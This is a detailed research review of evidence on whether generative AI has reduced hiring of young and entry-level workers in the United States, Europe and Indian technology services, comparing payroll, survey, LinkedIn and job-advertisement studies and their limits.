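The pandemic disrupted hiring and separation rates at American employers, but both had mostly recovered by 2022. Since then, both have fallen in every age group, in occupations with high and low AI exposure. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If employers had been dismissing unusual numbers of young programmers and call centre staff, it should have fallen less in the exposed occupations, or risen. Hiring of young workers,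 however, fell further in the exposed occupations, and this gap opened after 2022.

Workers can also drop out of a group without leaving their firm, by turning 26 or by moving to an occupation with a different exposure score. The economists found that neither had changed enough to matter.

A small drop in hiring could reduce young people's employment by as much as it fell in the ADP sample, even without layoffs. In a hypothetical example, the exposed occupations employ 100 people aged 22 to 25. In an ordinary year, 25 of them turn 26, 30 leave their employers and 55 join, so the number stays at 100. Then the job market cools and only 25 a year leave their employers. Employers now need 50 recruits a year to keep employment level, but they hire 47. Employment falls by three a year, or almost 11% over the three years and seven months of the study.

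In this example, five of the eight missing hires come from the cooler job market and three from employers choosing to shrink their young workforce. The real proportions are unknown. A general slowdown could also hit exposed occupations harder, since many of them require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later, the age at which the study's count begins. The economists reasonably respond that they find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds. They also calculate that firms hired too few exposed young workers to replace those who left.

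The separation rate counts quits as well as layoffs. People quit less when jobs are scarce, so layoffs could have risen a little while total separations fell. Hyman and colleagues (2026), whose work the Stanford economists cite, found suggestive evidence in California's unemployment insurance claims that layoffs had become more common among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. But extra layoffs can't explain the fall in young people's employment if total separations went down.

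Hires in these data also include people changing jobs. A 24-year-old who moves from one bank to another counts as a new hire at the second. If young people change employers less often, the hiring rate falls even if just as many beginners find work. Less job switching can't be the full explanation, because employment also fell, and a move between two employers doesn't change total employment. But the drop in the hiring rate could be larger than the drop in first jobs.

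With those qualifications, the payroll evidence supports the writers who said that layoffs were the wrong thing to watch. Someone who only counted layoffs at these firms would have seen nothing unusual happening to young workers. The evidence can't show what happened at Amazon, Block, Atlassian or Meta in particular, because ADP removes firms' names before the economists see the records.

### Automation and complementary use

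If AI is part of the reason young people's employment is falling, it should fall most in occupations where people use AI to do the work, and less where they use it as an assistant. The Anthropic Economic Index allows a rough test, because Claude classifies conversations by these two kinds of use. A user who tells it to format a document, or keeps pasting in error messages until it has fixed some code, is automating. Someone who works through several drafts of a marketing plan with it, asks it to explain a subject or has it check finished work is using it as an assistant.

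The economists used one regression to compare occupations by automation use, complementary use and overall use of Claude. For workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation use (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with employment growth that was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with slightly higher growth, about 2 points, for workers aged 41 to 49. Newer data from the index, released between September 2025 and April 2026, gave similar results.

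The automation result is fairly strong evidence that the type of AI use matters. The complementary result is weaker than the study's summary suggests, because "flat or rising" employment describes experienced workers better than young ones. The measure also ranks some occupations oddly. General maintenance and repair work has one of the highest shares of complementary use in the first release, presumably because the few workers who use Claude ask it for advice. The results are similar when occupations that hardly use Claude are excluded. But Claude is only one of several popular AI models, and its users may not be typical.

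Employment of young people in the most exposed group also fell more in states where people use Claude more, relative to the size of the workforce. It fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in those with the lowest. This fits the idea that AI adoption contributed to the decline, though high-use states probably differ from the rest in other ways.

### Pay

There is little sign that employers who want less junior work have paid juniors less instead of hiring fewer of them. Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers.

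Average pay can mislead because a firm that stops recruiting is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff. The economists therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Both effects are tiny compared with the change in employment.

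Employers may be reluctant to cut salaries, at least in the short run. The data also leave out bonuses, overtime, commission and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so a cut in total pay could have gone unnoticed.

### Updates since the August revision

ADP's research arm and Stanford launched a public dashboard in 2026 to repeat the main calculations every month. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June that "whatever it is, it's not going away."

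In *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's report on the July 2026 data, Richardson writes that employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month with a year-on-year fall. The fall in June was 4.3%, according to ADP Research, but one month of slower decline is not a recovery. The run began in October 2023, and declines before 2024 probably had causes other than AI, according to notes on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website.

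Young people's employment in the least exposed jobs has stopped growing. It was flat over the year to July, so the recent gap comes almost entirely from the decline in exposed jobs. Among 26–30 year-olds, employment also fell in highly exposed jobs, by 2.1%, while it rose 1.8% in the least exposed. Part of this decline could reflect weaker hiring in earlier years, since someone who failed to get an exposed job at 23 in 2023 is now 26 and is missing from the older group's employment in those jobs as well.

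Young women have done worse than young men. Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% a year for men of the same age. Women have also had slower growth in the least exposed jobs, so exposure to AI explains only part of the difference. But a larger share of women work in the most exposed occupations, which account for 43.8% of women's employment and 32.4% of men's.

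These monthly figures don't exactly continue the study's series. The dashboard uses firms with five years of unbroken records and moves that window forward each month, so the set of firms keeps changing. At launch, it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. The lab last updated it on 21 October 2026.

### How far the sample represents the country

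The ADP sample is very large but not representative. It over-represents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, under-represents shops and restaurants, and includes almost no firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

The study's panel includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP throughout. Such firms tend to grow, and employment in the panel rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in American payroll employment. When the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell 3.7%, though the contrast between young workers in more and less exposed jobs looked similar. If start-ups are hiring the beginners that large firms no longer want, the study would still mostly miss it.

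About 30% of the job titles are missing. Where possible, the economists fill a gap with the same worker's previous title or, if there is none, the next one on record. They say this makes little difference. The direction of the results is the same without it, but the size differs somewhat. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell 12% with the gaps filled, 8% with no filling, and 7% with previous titles only. Using later titles may exaggerate the fall, because a title missing in 2022 can be filled from years of later records, while one missing in June 2026 has no later records. That would affect the less exposed groups too, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the groups it could explain.

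The most serious doubt comes from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey with results through 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth in the ADP sample was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. In the survey it was only 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, does not resolve the discrepancy.

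The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did 7 points worse than the least exposed in the ADP sample and 25 points better in the survey. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024 to reflect new estimates of immigration. But without the weights, the overall gap in the survey only grows from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far short of 13.2.

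The survey data can't yet show whether the gap has widened since 2024. For the period they cover, they suggest that young people in offices, banks and software firms did fall behind, but that the ADP sample greatly overstates the problem across the whole economy. The 19% shortfall is good evidence about the large, established employers in that sample, but a poor estimate for the United States.

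## What other hiring data show in the United States and Europe

The ADP payroll records cover only ADP's clients, and a large government survey suggests that they overstate the national problem. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in household interviews, government wage records, LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Most of the American sources show fewer young people getting into AI-exposed work, but they differ on how many fewer. European results are mixed. A Danish study, which has the best information on which workplaces use AI, found that those workplaces had not cut back on beginners any more than others had.

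### Young people starting jobs

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, estimate that young people's entry into exposed occupations has fallen 14%. They used the Current Population Survey, which re-interviews the same households and so shows when someone has a job they did not have the month before. They counted an occupation as exposed if people already use Claude for much of its work, and gave uses that automate work twice the weight of uses that complement it. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations hardly appear in Claude's records, such as cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

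Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this share held steady. The share who started one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. Over the whole period since ChatGPT came out, that share averaged 14% less than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. The drop was presumably larger by the end of the data, since the two shares only moved apart in 2024. The economists found no such drop among workers over 25.

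Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who didn't take an exposed job may have stayed where they were, found different work or gone back to university. Surveys also record job changes imperfectly. According to TechInformed, the chart of these results first appeared with the labels of the two groups swapped, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March 2026. Early readers could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion.

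The same study found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers of any age. This is less reassuring for young people because the survey sorts unemployed people by their previous job, so it can't count a graduate who has never worked as an unemployed programmer. If she stops looking for work and enrols in a master's course, the survey doesn't count her as unemployed.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), two Dallas Fed economists, checked the ADP pattern using the same survey as Anthropic. Their paper, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that employment had fallen more in exposed occupations, but only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment was slight. This supports Anthropic's result less than a finding from a separate source would, because any quirk in the survey would affect both.

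Government wage records avoid the survey's small samples. American employers report their workers' pay to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports into a dataset of workers and employers, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The results don't depend on who buys payroll services from ADP or who answers a survey.

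*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used tables from these records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. The tables show industries but not occupations, so Tucker ranked each combination of industry and state by its exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, hires of young workers dropped immediately after the release of ChatGPT and stayed low. Their employment fell 12% over ten quarters, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Greater exposure was linked to fewer young hires in most sectors.

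By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered, but Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of young people still employed there. For example, an industry that employs 1,000 young people and hires 200 a quarter has a hiring rate of 20%. If employment falls to 880, hiring 176 a quarter gives the same rate, with 24 fewer people hired each quarter.

Ranking industries is cruder than ranking occupations, because a cook in a bank's canteen counts as exposed while a bookkeeper at a building firm probably doesn't. Tucker also found some evidence that trends in these industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. Tucker's findings are still the best independent support for the payroll study. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the raw patterns in the two datasets as broadly consistent by age and industry.

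### American firms that recruit people to install AI

Exposure measures can't show whether an employer uses AI. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, firms that use it should have cut that hiring more than firms that don't, unless firms that don't yet use it are cutting back because they expect to.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs. The May 2026 revision covers about 65 million workers at 281,111 American firms, with data up to March 2025. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. They used a language model to identify 131,845 advertisements for such jobs among the 603,152 that contained AI-related keywords. By this measure, 10,433 firms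 were adopters, or 3.7% of the sample.

The economists then used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in junior employment at adopters and subtracted the change at other firms, which served as an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The method works only if junior employment would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups, as it did from 2015 to 2022. In early 2023 junior employment at adopters began to fall behind, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than the comparison implied. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

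A firm in trouble might lay off all kinds of staff, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm. Junior employment again fell by about 9% relative to senior employment, with the largest declines in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was greater for juniors from middle-tier universities than for graduates of the most and least selective ones.

The payroll data group workers by age, while Revelio's software classifies positions as entry-level or junior using the job title and the worker's history and age. A 40-year-old in her first office job could therefore count as junior. This method is closer to the definition of an entry-level job than an age band is, but it depends on the software classifying positions correctly.

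The fall came from fewer hires rather than more departures. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implied, which the study describes as a drop of about 80%. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* repeats that figure, but it is almost certainly far too high for adopters. It comes from dividing 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average number of junior hires across all firms in the sample, most of them small. Adopters are about five times as large as the other firms and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a drop of around 25%.

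The study's employment figures also fit a fall in junior hiring of about 25% much better than one of 80%. The average adopter has about 225 juniors. Departures fell by about one a quarter, which partly offset the fall in hiring and left a net loss of about three juniors a quarter, or 26 over the nine quarters to March 2025. That is 12% of the adopter's juniors, close to the main estimate of 9%. If junior hiring had fallen 80%, the average adopter would have lost more than 40% of its juniors.

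The timing does not quite fit the idea that adoption itself reduced hiring. Junior employment began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, when only a small minority of the 10,433 firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to take over the work. In a separate analysis, they measured time from each firm's first integrator advertisement and found that junior employment begins to fall about two quarters after it and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption matters, since a shock that hit every firm in early 2023 would not produce declines timed to each firm's own advertisement.

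But about half of the adopters are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the other firms. The measure also misses firms whose employees use AI but that never advertised for an integrator, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. The economists left out the roughly 800 firms that had hired the most people since 2021, presumably including Amazon, but adding them back did not change the main result.

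Even if the finding is correct, it explains little of any national decline in junior jobs. Adopters account for 16% of all jobs in the sample and perhaps one in eight of the junior jobs, so a 9% loss of junior jobs at these firms removes about 1% of the sample's total. The rest of any decline would have to come from firms that use AI without advertising for an integrator, firms that expect to use it, or something else.

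### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Danish data allow a more direct test because researchers asked workers what their employers were doing. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, customer support specialists and teachers. In their latest survey, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked the responses to official records of the workers' jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024.

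The economists found a decline in early-career jobs in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But when they compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't, they found no difference in what had happened to beginners. The two groups also had similar changes in total hours, job creation and the kinds of people they hired and lost. The result was the same at workplaces that had bought their own chatbots and trained staff to use them.

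Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of no effect in Denmark conflicts with the American results, because their study could have detected a decline as large as the American one. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in the occupations they studied. If workplaces that encouraged AI use had lost 9% of these workers, as American adopters did, and kept everyone else, the share would have fallen to about 7.3%, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a drop of more than about a third of a point relative to other workplaces.

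They also calculated how much of the national decline could be explained by workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which made up about 43% of the total. The early-career share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even if each of these workplaces had seen a drop of 0.33 points, the largest the data allow, together they would account for about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

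The study's main weakness is that people at the other workplaces used AI too. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had still used them on the job and about 7% used them daily. Encouragement, company chatbots and training together raised daily use only to 28%. The study therefore compares more AI use with less, at a time when most people did not use these tools every day.

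The comparison also cannot detect a cut that both groups made equally. If managers everywhere read that AI would soon write code and stopped recruiting junior programmers, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use would show the same fall as the others. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible causes of the national decline. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that employers had already replaced Danish beginners with chatbots by 2024, but much weaker evidence against the claim that employers hired fewer beginners because of what they expected from AI.

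Most chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new tasks, such as checking the chatbots' output. Almost all respondents said chatbots had not affected their pay, which matches the official records. An employer whose staff save half an hour a day and fill it with other work has no obvious reason to hire fewer people.

### Exposed firms and occupations elsewhere in Europe

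*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compared British firms and occupations by their exposure to AI. Unlike the American study of adopters, it had no information on whether any firm used AI. A firm counts as highly exposed if it employs many people whose tasks AI could speed up. Using 75 million records of people's time in jobs, Klein Teeselink found that the most exposed firms had cut total employment by 4.5% within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, according to British Progress. Junior positions fell by 5.8%, according to PoliticsHome.

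The 4.5% figure reported in the press applies to firms at the extreme of the exposure scale, and few firms are like them. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) summarizes the British study and reports an estimated fall in employment of only 0.3% for a more typical difference in exposure, one standard deviation.

Klein Teeselink also found that salaries fell in exposed British firms, mostly in high-wage industries and occupations, whereas the American payroll data showed little effect on pay. In the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), he said the results might simply reflect firms recruiting less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. He did not think his study settled whether AI was replacing workers or helping them.

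British vacancies in AI-exposed roles were falling before ChatGPT's release and dropped further just after it, but they have risen since the summer of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026). Tax records show that private-sector employment in several vulnerable sectors has grown since ChatGPT appeared. Neither series counts entry-level jobs separately, so a sector could add experienced staff and still recruit fewer graduates.

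In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) applied the payroll study's method to official records. According to Hernæs and Kostøl, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025, while employment of the oldest workers rose slightly. The Swedish economists attribute part of the decline to higher interest rates. A similar study in Finland found no clear effect.

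The most recent European data come from Norway, where Hernæs and Kostøl used records of all private-sector employees up to February 2026. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown 0.1% since October 2022, practically the same as the 0.3% growth in the least exposed. Among young workers, they found some decline in selected occupations such as software development. But when they ranked every occupation by exposure, young workers had not clearly fallen behind in the most exposed fifth. They call this estimate an "imprecise zero", meaning that the data would also fit a moderate fall or rise.

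The contrast between software developers and the full ranking shows that a few examples can mislead. A researcher who starts with occupations that people already believe AI is destroying may find a decline in them and still be wrong about exposed occupations in general.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are quick to collect and describe the work in detail, but they are weaker evidence than records of hires. An advertisement shows that an employer was looking for someone, but not whether anyone got the job, how old they were or whether they had worked before. Recruitment agencies also post vacancies for other companies, so a researcher can count one job several times or assign it to the wrong firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped the 1% of firms with the most advertisements per hire because many were recruiters.

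Employers can also move work between job titles. Massenkoff and McCrory note that advertisements for one exposed role may fall while those for a related role rise. Advertisements, like hires, also fall when fewer staff quit.

Despite those limits, the advertisements suggest that junior jobs are changing. Advertisements for the junior roles most exposed to AI are seven times as likely as those for the least exposed to list traditionally senior skills such as leadership, according to AI Magazine (2026). Entry-level roles that list such skills have grown 35% since 2019, while early-career advertisements overall have been flat in the most exposed sectors.

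The sevenfold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since it could mean 7% of advertisements compared with 1%, or 70% compared with 10%. The growth figure is more useful. If the total is flat while the share of advertisements listing senior skills rises, there must be fewer openings for people who don't yet have those skills. A count of jobs labelled entry-level would not show this. But some employers may just be writing more ambitious advertisements and hiring the same kind of graduates.

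Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the tasks in job advertisements instead of the skills, using a language model to match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior advertisements than in those of other firms. Advertisements for senior jobs showed no such change. The result for juniors is only marginally significant, but it is direct evidence of what employers want beginners to do.

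They did not find senior tasks moving into junior advertisements, which seems to conflict with the growth in junior roles that ask for leadership. Both findings can be right, since an employer can ask a junior for leadership skills without giving them a senior person's work. If so, beginners are losing routine tasks without gaining more advanced ones.

Researchers at the New York Fed who studied job advertisements were more cautious. In passages quoted by IntuitionLabs, they wrote that junior and senior hiring in highly exposed occupations was moving "broadly in parallel", and that it was hard to blame AI alone for the entry-level slowdown. That contradicts the LinkedIn data, in which junior and senior employment clearly diverge. The results may differ partly because the Fed researchers measured advertisements, while the LinkedIn data track people in jobs. If a firm advertises fewer posts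 at both levels but its senior staff stay longer, it will end up with fewer juniors and about as many seniors.

British job advertisements were 5.5% lower in the second quarter of 2025 than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued, according to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025). Vacancies in exposed occupations have been rising since mid-2024, but they can still be below their earlier trend. Across 39 countries, advertisements in exposed occupations fell 6.1%, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. They fell more in countries where the law makes it hard to dismiss people. The researchers think employers there are reluctant to hire someone whose work AI might soon do.

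### Layoffs and total employment

Most of these studies find that firms hired fewer people, with no rise in departures. However, Hyman and colleagues' study of California found signs in unemployment insurance claims that layoffs had become more common among exposed graduates. It would be surprising if AI affected only hiring, and a modest rise in layoffs is compatible with all the LinkedIn and payroll data, so "no layoffs" is too strong a summary.

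In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that AI's effect on the overall American job market was barely visible. One of them, Molly Kinder of Brookings, told Money that it looked "more like an evolution than an overnight jobs revolution". The researchers had tracked changes in the mix of occupations, reasoning that a serious disruption would move people from some kinds of work to others.

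This doesn't contradict the findings on beginners. The 19% shortfall in young workers' exposed jobs is only about 1% of all employment in the ADP sample, which would barely alter the national mix of occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of unemployment rates also could detect a difference of about one percentage point but not a much smaller one. It would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%. So there has probably been no such recession, but a serious problem for people in their early twenties could still be too small to see.

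### Why the results differ

| Study | Country | Beginners | Comparison | Result for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Ages 22–25 | Exposed and unexposed occupations | Entry into exposed jobs down 14%, barely significant |
| Tucker | US | Ages 22–24 | More and less exposed industries | Employment down 12% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US | Entry-level and junior posts | Firms that did and didn't recruit AI integrators | Employment down 9% |
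| Klein Teeselink | UK | Junior posts | More and less exposed firms | Employment down 5.8% at the most exposed |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Sweden | Ages 22–25 | Occupations by exposure | Employment down 5.5% in the most exposed |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Early-career workers | Workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots | No difference |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norway | Ages 21–30 | Occupations by exposure | No clear difference |

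Differences in age range explain some of the disagreement between the American and Norwegian data. In the American payroll data, the gap is widest at ages 22 to 25 and much smaller in the late twenties, while the Norwegian group runs from 21 to 30. If employment in exposed jobs fell 13% among workers under 26, who made up 40% of the group, and didn't change among the rest, the whole group would show a fall of only about 5%. An imprecise estimate could easily be unable to distinguish that from no change.

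Differences in employment law and AI use explain less of the variation between countries than one might expect. Denmark resembles the United States in how easily employers can hire and dismiss people, and it had a similar decline in early-career jobs. Norway protects employees strongly, so the 39-country study implies that its employers should have cut recruitment more than most. Norwegians also use AI heavily, and Microsoft ranks the country third in the world. Neither employment law nor low adoption is therefore a good explanation for the weak Norwegian result.

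The difference in how the studies define adoption matters more. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot requires little commitment from an employer, and 43% of the Danish workplaces did it. Advertising for someone to build AI into the business is a much bigger commitment, and under 4% of the American firms did it. Both studies could be right if AI reduces junior hiring only where a firm reorganises its work around it. But the American firms chose to adopt AI, and something else about them, such as a plan to run with fewer juniors, could explain both the job advertisements and the lower junior hiring. The Danish result at workplaces with company chatbots and training makes this second explanation somewhat more likely, though those measures are still far less than reorganising a business.

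The choice of exposure measure can also change a study's result. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, including how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home. Five of the seven studies in the table compare exposed with less exposed work, so if one of these differences caused the decline, all five could be wrong in the same direction.

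Both comparisons of adopters are also getting old. The Danish data stop in December 2024 and the American data in March 2025, while the ADP gap kept widening into the middle of 2026. AI models have since become far better at doing whole tasks unaided, so a Danish employer who only encouraged chatbot use in 2024 might well make different hiring decisions with today's tools.

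## Hiring of new graduates in Indian technology services

India's technology services companies, which write and run software for foreign clients, built their business on hiring large numbers of new graduates, known in India as freshers, and training them as engineers. The industry employs about 6 million people and contributes about 7% of India's GDP, according to *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), the Chinese website Huxiu's translation of a Financial Times article by Chris Kay.

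Hiring of new graduates in Indian technology services has fallen by about two thirds since 2021–22. AI probably explains some of this, but hiring was exceptionally high that year, and estimates of the decline due to AI are either much smaller than the total or fairly uncertain.

### How the Indian model works

Companies visit engineering colleges, test final-year students and make many of their offers before the students graduate. Kaul describes the formula for students as going to an average or good engineering college and getting hired en masse. Pokharna explains that the companies took on graduates who could do little useful work at first, gave them structured training and moved them into more valuable roles over time. Training typically lasts some months, during which the company pays its recruits and earns nothing from them.

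Recruits then join client projects, where they test software, fix small faults, answer support requests and write routine code. Under the traditional contract, the client pays for each person on the project, so a fresher brings in money from the first day of client work. After a few years, some freshers lead small teams and others leave, and new graduates take their places. This makes the workforce a pyramid, with many juniors, fewer team leaders and very few senior managers.

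The pyramid keeps costs down. Pokharna puts starting salaries at 3.5 to 4.5 lakh rupees a year (a lakh is 100,000). The table compares two hypothetical teams of ten, one with the usual number of juniors and one in which people have been promoted and the company has hired few replacements. The client pays 15 lakh a year for each team member.

| | Annual pay per person | Usual team | Older team |
|---|---|---|---|
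| Juniors | 4 lakh | 6 | 3 |
| Team leaders | 12 lakh | 3 | 5 |
| Senior managers | 30 lakh | 1 | 2 |
| Total pay | | 90 lakh | 132 lakh |
| Client pays | | 150 lakh | 150 lakh |
| Left over | | 60 lakh | 18 lakh |

Both teams bring in the same revenue, but the older one leaves less than a third as much for other costs and profit. A company that promotes its staff therefore has to keep recruiting beginners or persuade clients to pay more.

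AI's effect on the company's incentive to cut junior staff depends on how the client pays. Suppose seven people with AI tools can do the work of the usual team of ten. If the client pays per person, removing three juniors saves the company 12 lakh in pay but loses it 45 lakh in fees, so it has no reason to remove them until the client insists. If the client pays a fixed price for the whole project, the company keeps the saving and has a strong reason to cut. AI can reduce fresher hiring in India even where the Indian employer makes little use of it, because the client asks for fewer people.

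India is also an unusually direct test of the claim that first jobs are a training system. At most employers it is hard to say how much of a junior's job is training, but Indian technology companies set aside months for it and then promoted from within. When they recruit 1,000 fewer freshers, close to 1,000 training places disappear. It will take years to find out whether a shortage of experienced engineers follows.

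### How far fresher intake has fallen

The most often quoted figure comes from staffing firms, via The Economic Times. Kaul cites it as a fall in the technology sector's annual fresher intake from around 380,000 in 2021–22 to about 120,000 in 2024–25, which is a drop of 68%. The first of these financial years ended in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Another estimate puts the intake at only 60,000 to 70,000 in 2023–24. This is compatible with the 120,000 figure, which is for a later year. If both are right, intake fell by more than 80% in two years and then nearly doubled, so at least some companies hired more new graduates while AI was improving. That would count against the view that AI explains most of the fall.

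They may also count different things. One total could cover the whole technology sector and another only the outsourcing companies. One might count freshers hired and another net growth in jobs. A graduate who receives an offer in March and starts in September is counted in one year if the staffing firm counts offers and in the next if it counts arrivals. The estimate of 60,000 to 70,000 has no clear origin, so the apparent rebound is weak evidence for any argument. The longer fall is too large for these differences to explain easily.

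More recent figures count vacancies. Technology companies had 10,000 openings for people with up to two years' experience, down from 13,000 in May 2026 and 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to data from the staffing firm Xpheno published in Outlook Business. Technology vacancies of all kinds fell much less, by 17% in the year to June, when they were at their lowest in 28 months, Huxiu reports. These figures don't continue the annual series, and like other counts of advertisements they probably miss much campus recruitment. But they show no sign of a recovery, and in late October CNA was still reporting that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer graduates.

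Outlook Business also mentions Reliance Industries, which may have hired 90,000 fewer people in 2025–26 than the year before. This is weak evidence about freshers in technology, since Reliance is a conglomerate with a large retail business and the figure covers new employees of every kind. Kaul notes that Reliance reported more than 100,000 new hires even after that drop.

### What technology companies say about their own hiring

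*AI and Jobs*, by Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, is the Indian research council's study that Mint reported on in February. It surveyed 650 IT firms in ten cities, which responded between November 2025 and January 2026. The firms reported "a modest moderation in hiring", mostly at entry level, according to the study as quoted by DT Next. But 63% of firms wanted more candidates who combined knowledge of a client's industry with AI or data skills, according to Rediff's *AI adoption leading to moderation in entry-level hiring* (2026). The study also has a chapter on why demand is higher in occupations with greater AI exposure.

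The survey may show only a modest moderation in hiring, despite a fall of two thirds, partly because a survey of firms can give a company with 50 employees as much weight as one with 500,000. If ten very large firms halve their intake of new graduates and 640 smaller firms change nothing, most graduates will find the market far worse while the typical firm reports no change. The periods also differ, since the large fall is measured from the 2021–22 boom, whereas the survey covers what firms have done as they adopted AI. Read this way, the two results suggest that companies attribute only a small part of the decline to AI.

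OpenAI sponsored the study and would presumably prefer a finding of a modest slowdown in hiring to one of a collapse. But Indian IT companies have an incentive to overstate the decline, since they want foreign clients to see them as far advanced in AI.

### The World Bank's evidence

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported the World Bank's latest findings on India on 21 October under a headline that reads roughly, "Jobs were not lost to AI, but the first rung of the career ladder has slipped" (*विश्व बैंक रिपोर्ट*, 2026). Mint published a very similar argument seven months earlier.

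The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) reports that 23.4% of formal Indian firms use some form of AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States. So fewer than a quarter of formal Indian firms can have cut entry-level hiring because of AI they use themselves. Any others that cut it because of AI would have done so in anticipation or because their clients use AI.

In March and April 2026, the Bank's contractor also telephoned 1,355 Indian firms from an earlier, larger survey to ask them directly about AI and jobs (World Bank, 2026). The Bank's statisticians weighted the answers to represent registered businesses with five or more employees in manufacturing, construction, shops, transport, restaurants, IT and several other services. This sample represents Indian business far better than a list of firms that have made announcements. But technology services are a small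 part of it, so a national average could hide a large fall in fresher hiring at software companies. The survey also relies on managers to report their own motives, a weakness it shares with the American layoff counts.

An earlier World Bank study doesn't depend on what managers say. It found that generative AI had reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by around 20% in the white-collar occupations that were most exposed and easiest to automate, with entry-level workers and those just below the highest skill level among the worst hit (World Bank). The economists estimated the effect with a regression, which the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* sets out. In simplified form:

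listings = occupation effect + month effect + β × (after ChatGPT × AI exposure)

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as accountants always having more vacancies than translators. The month effect removes anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a recession. With both included, β measures how much further listings fell in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

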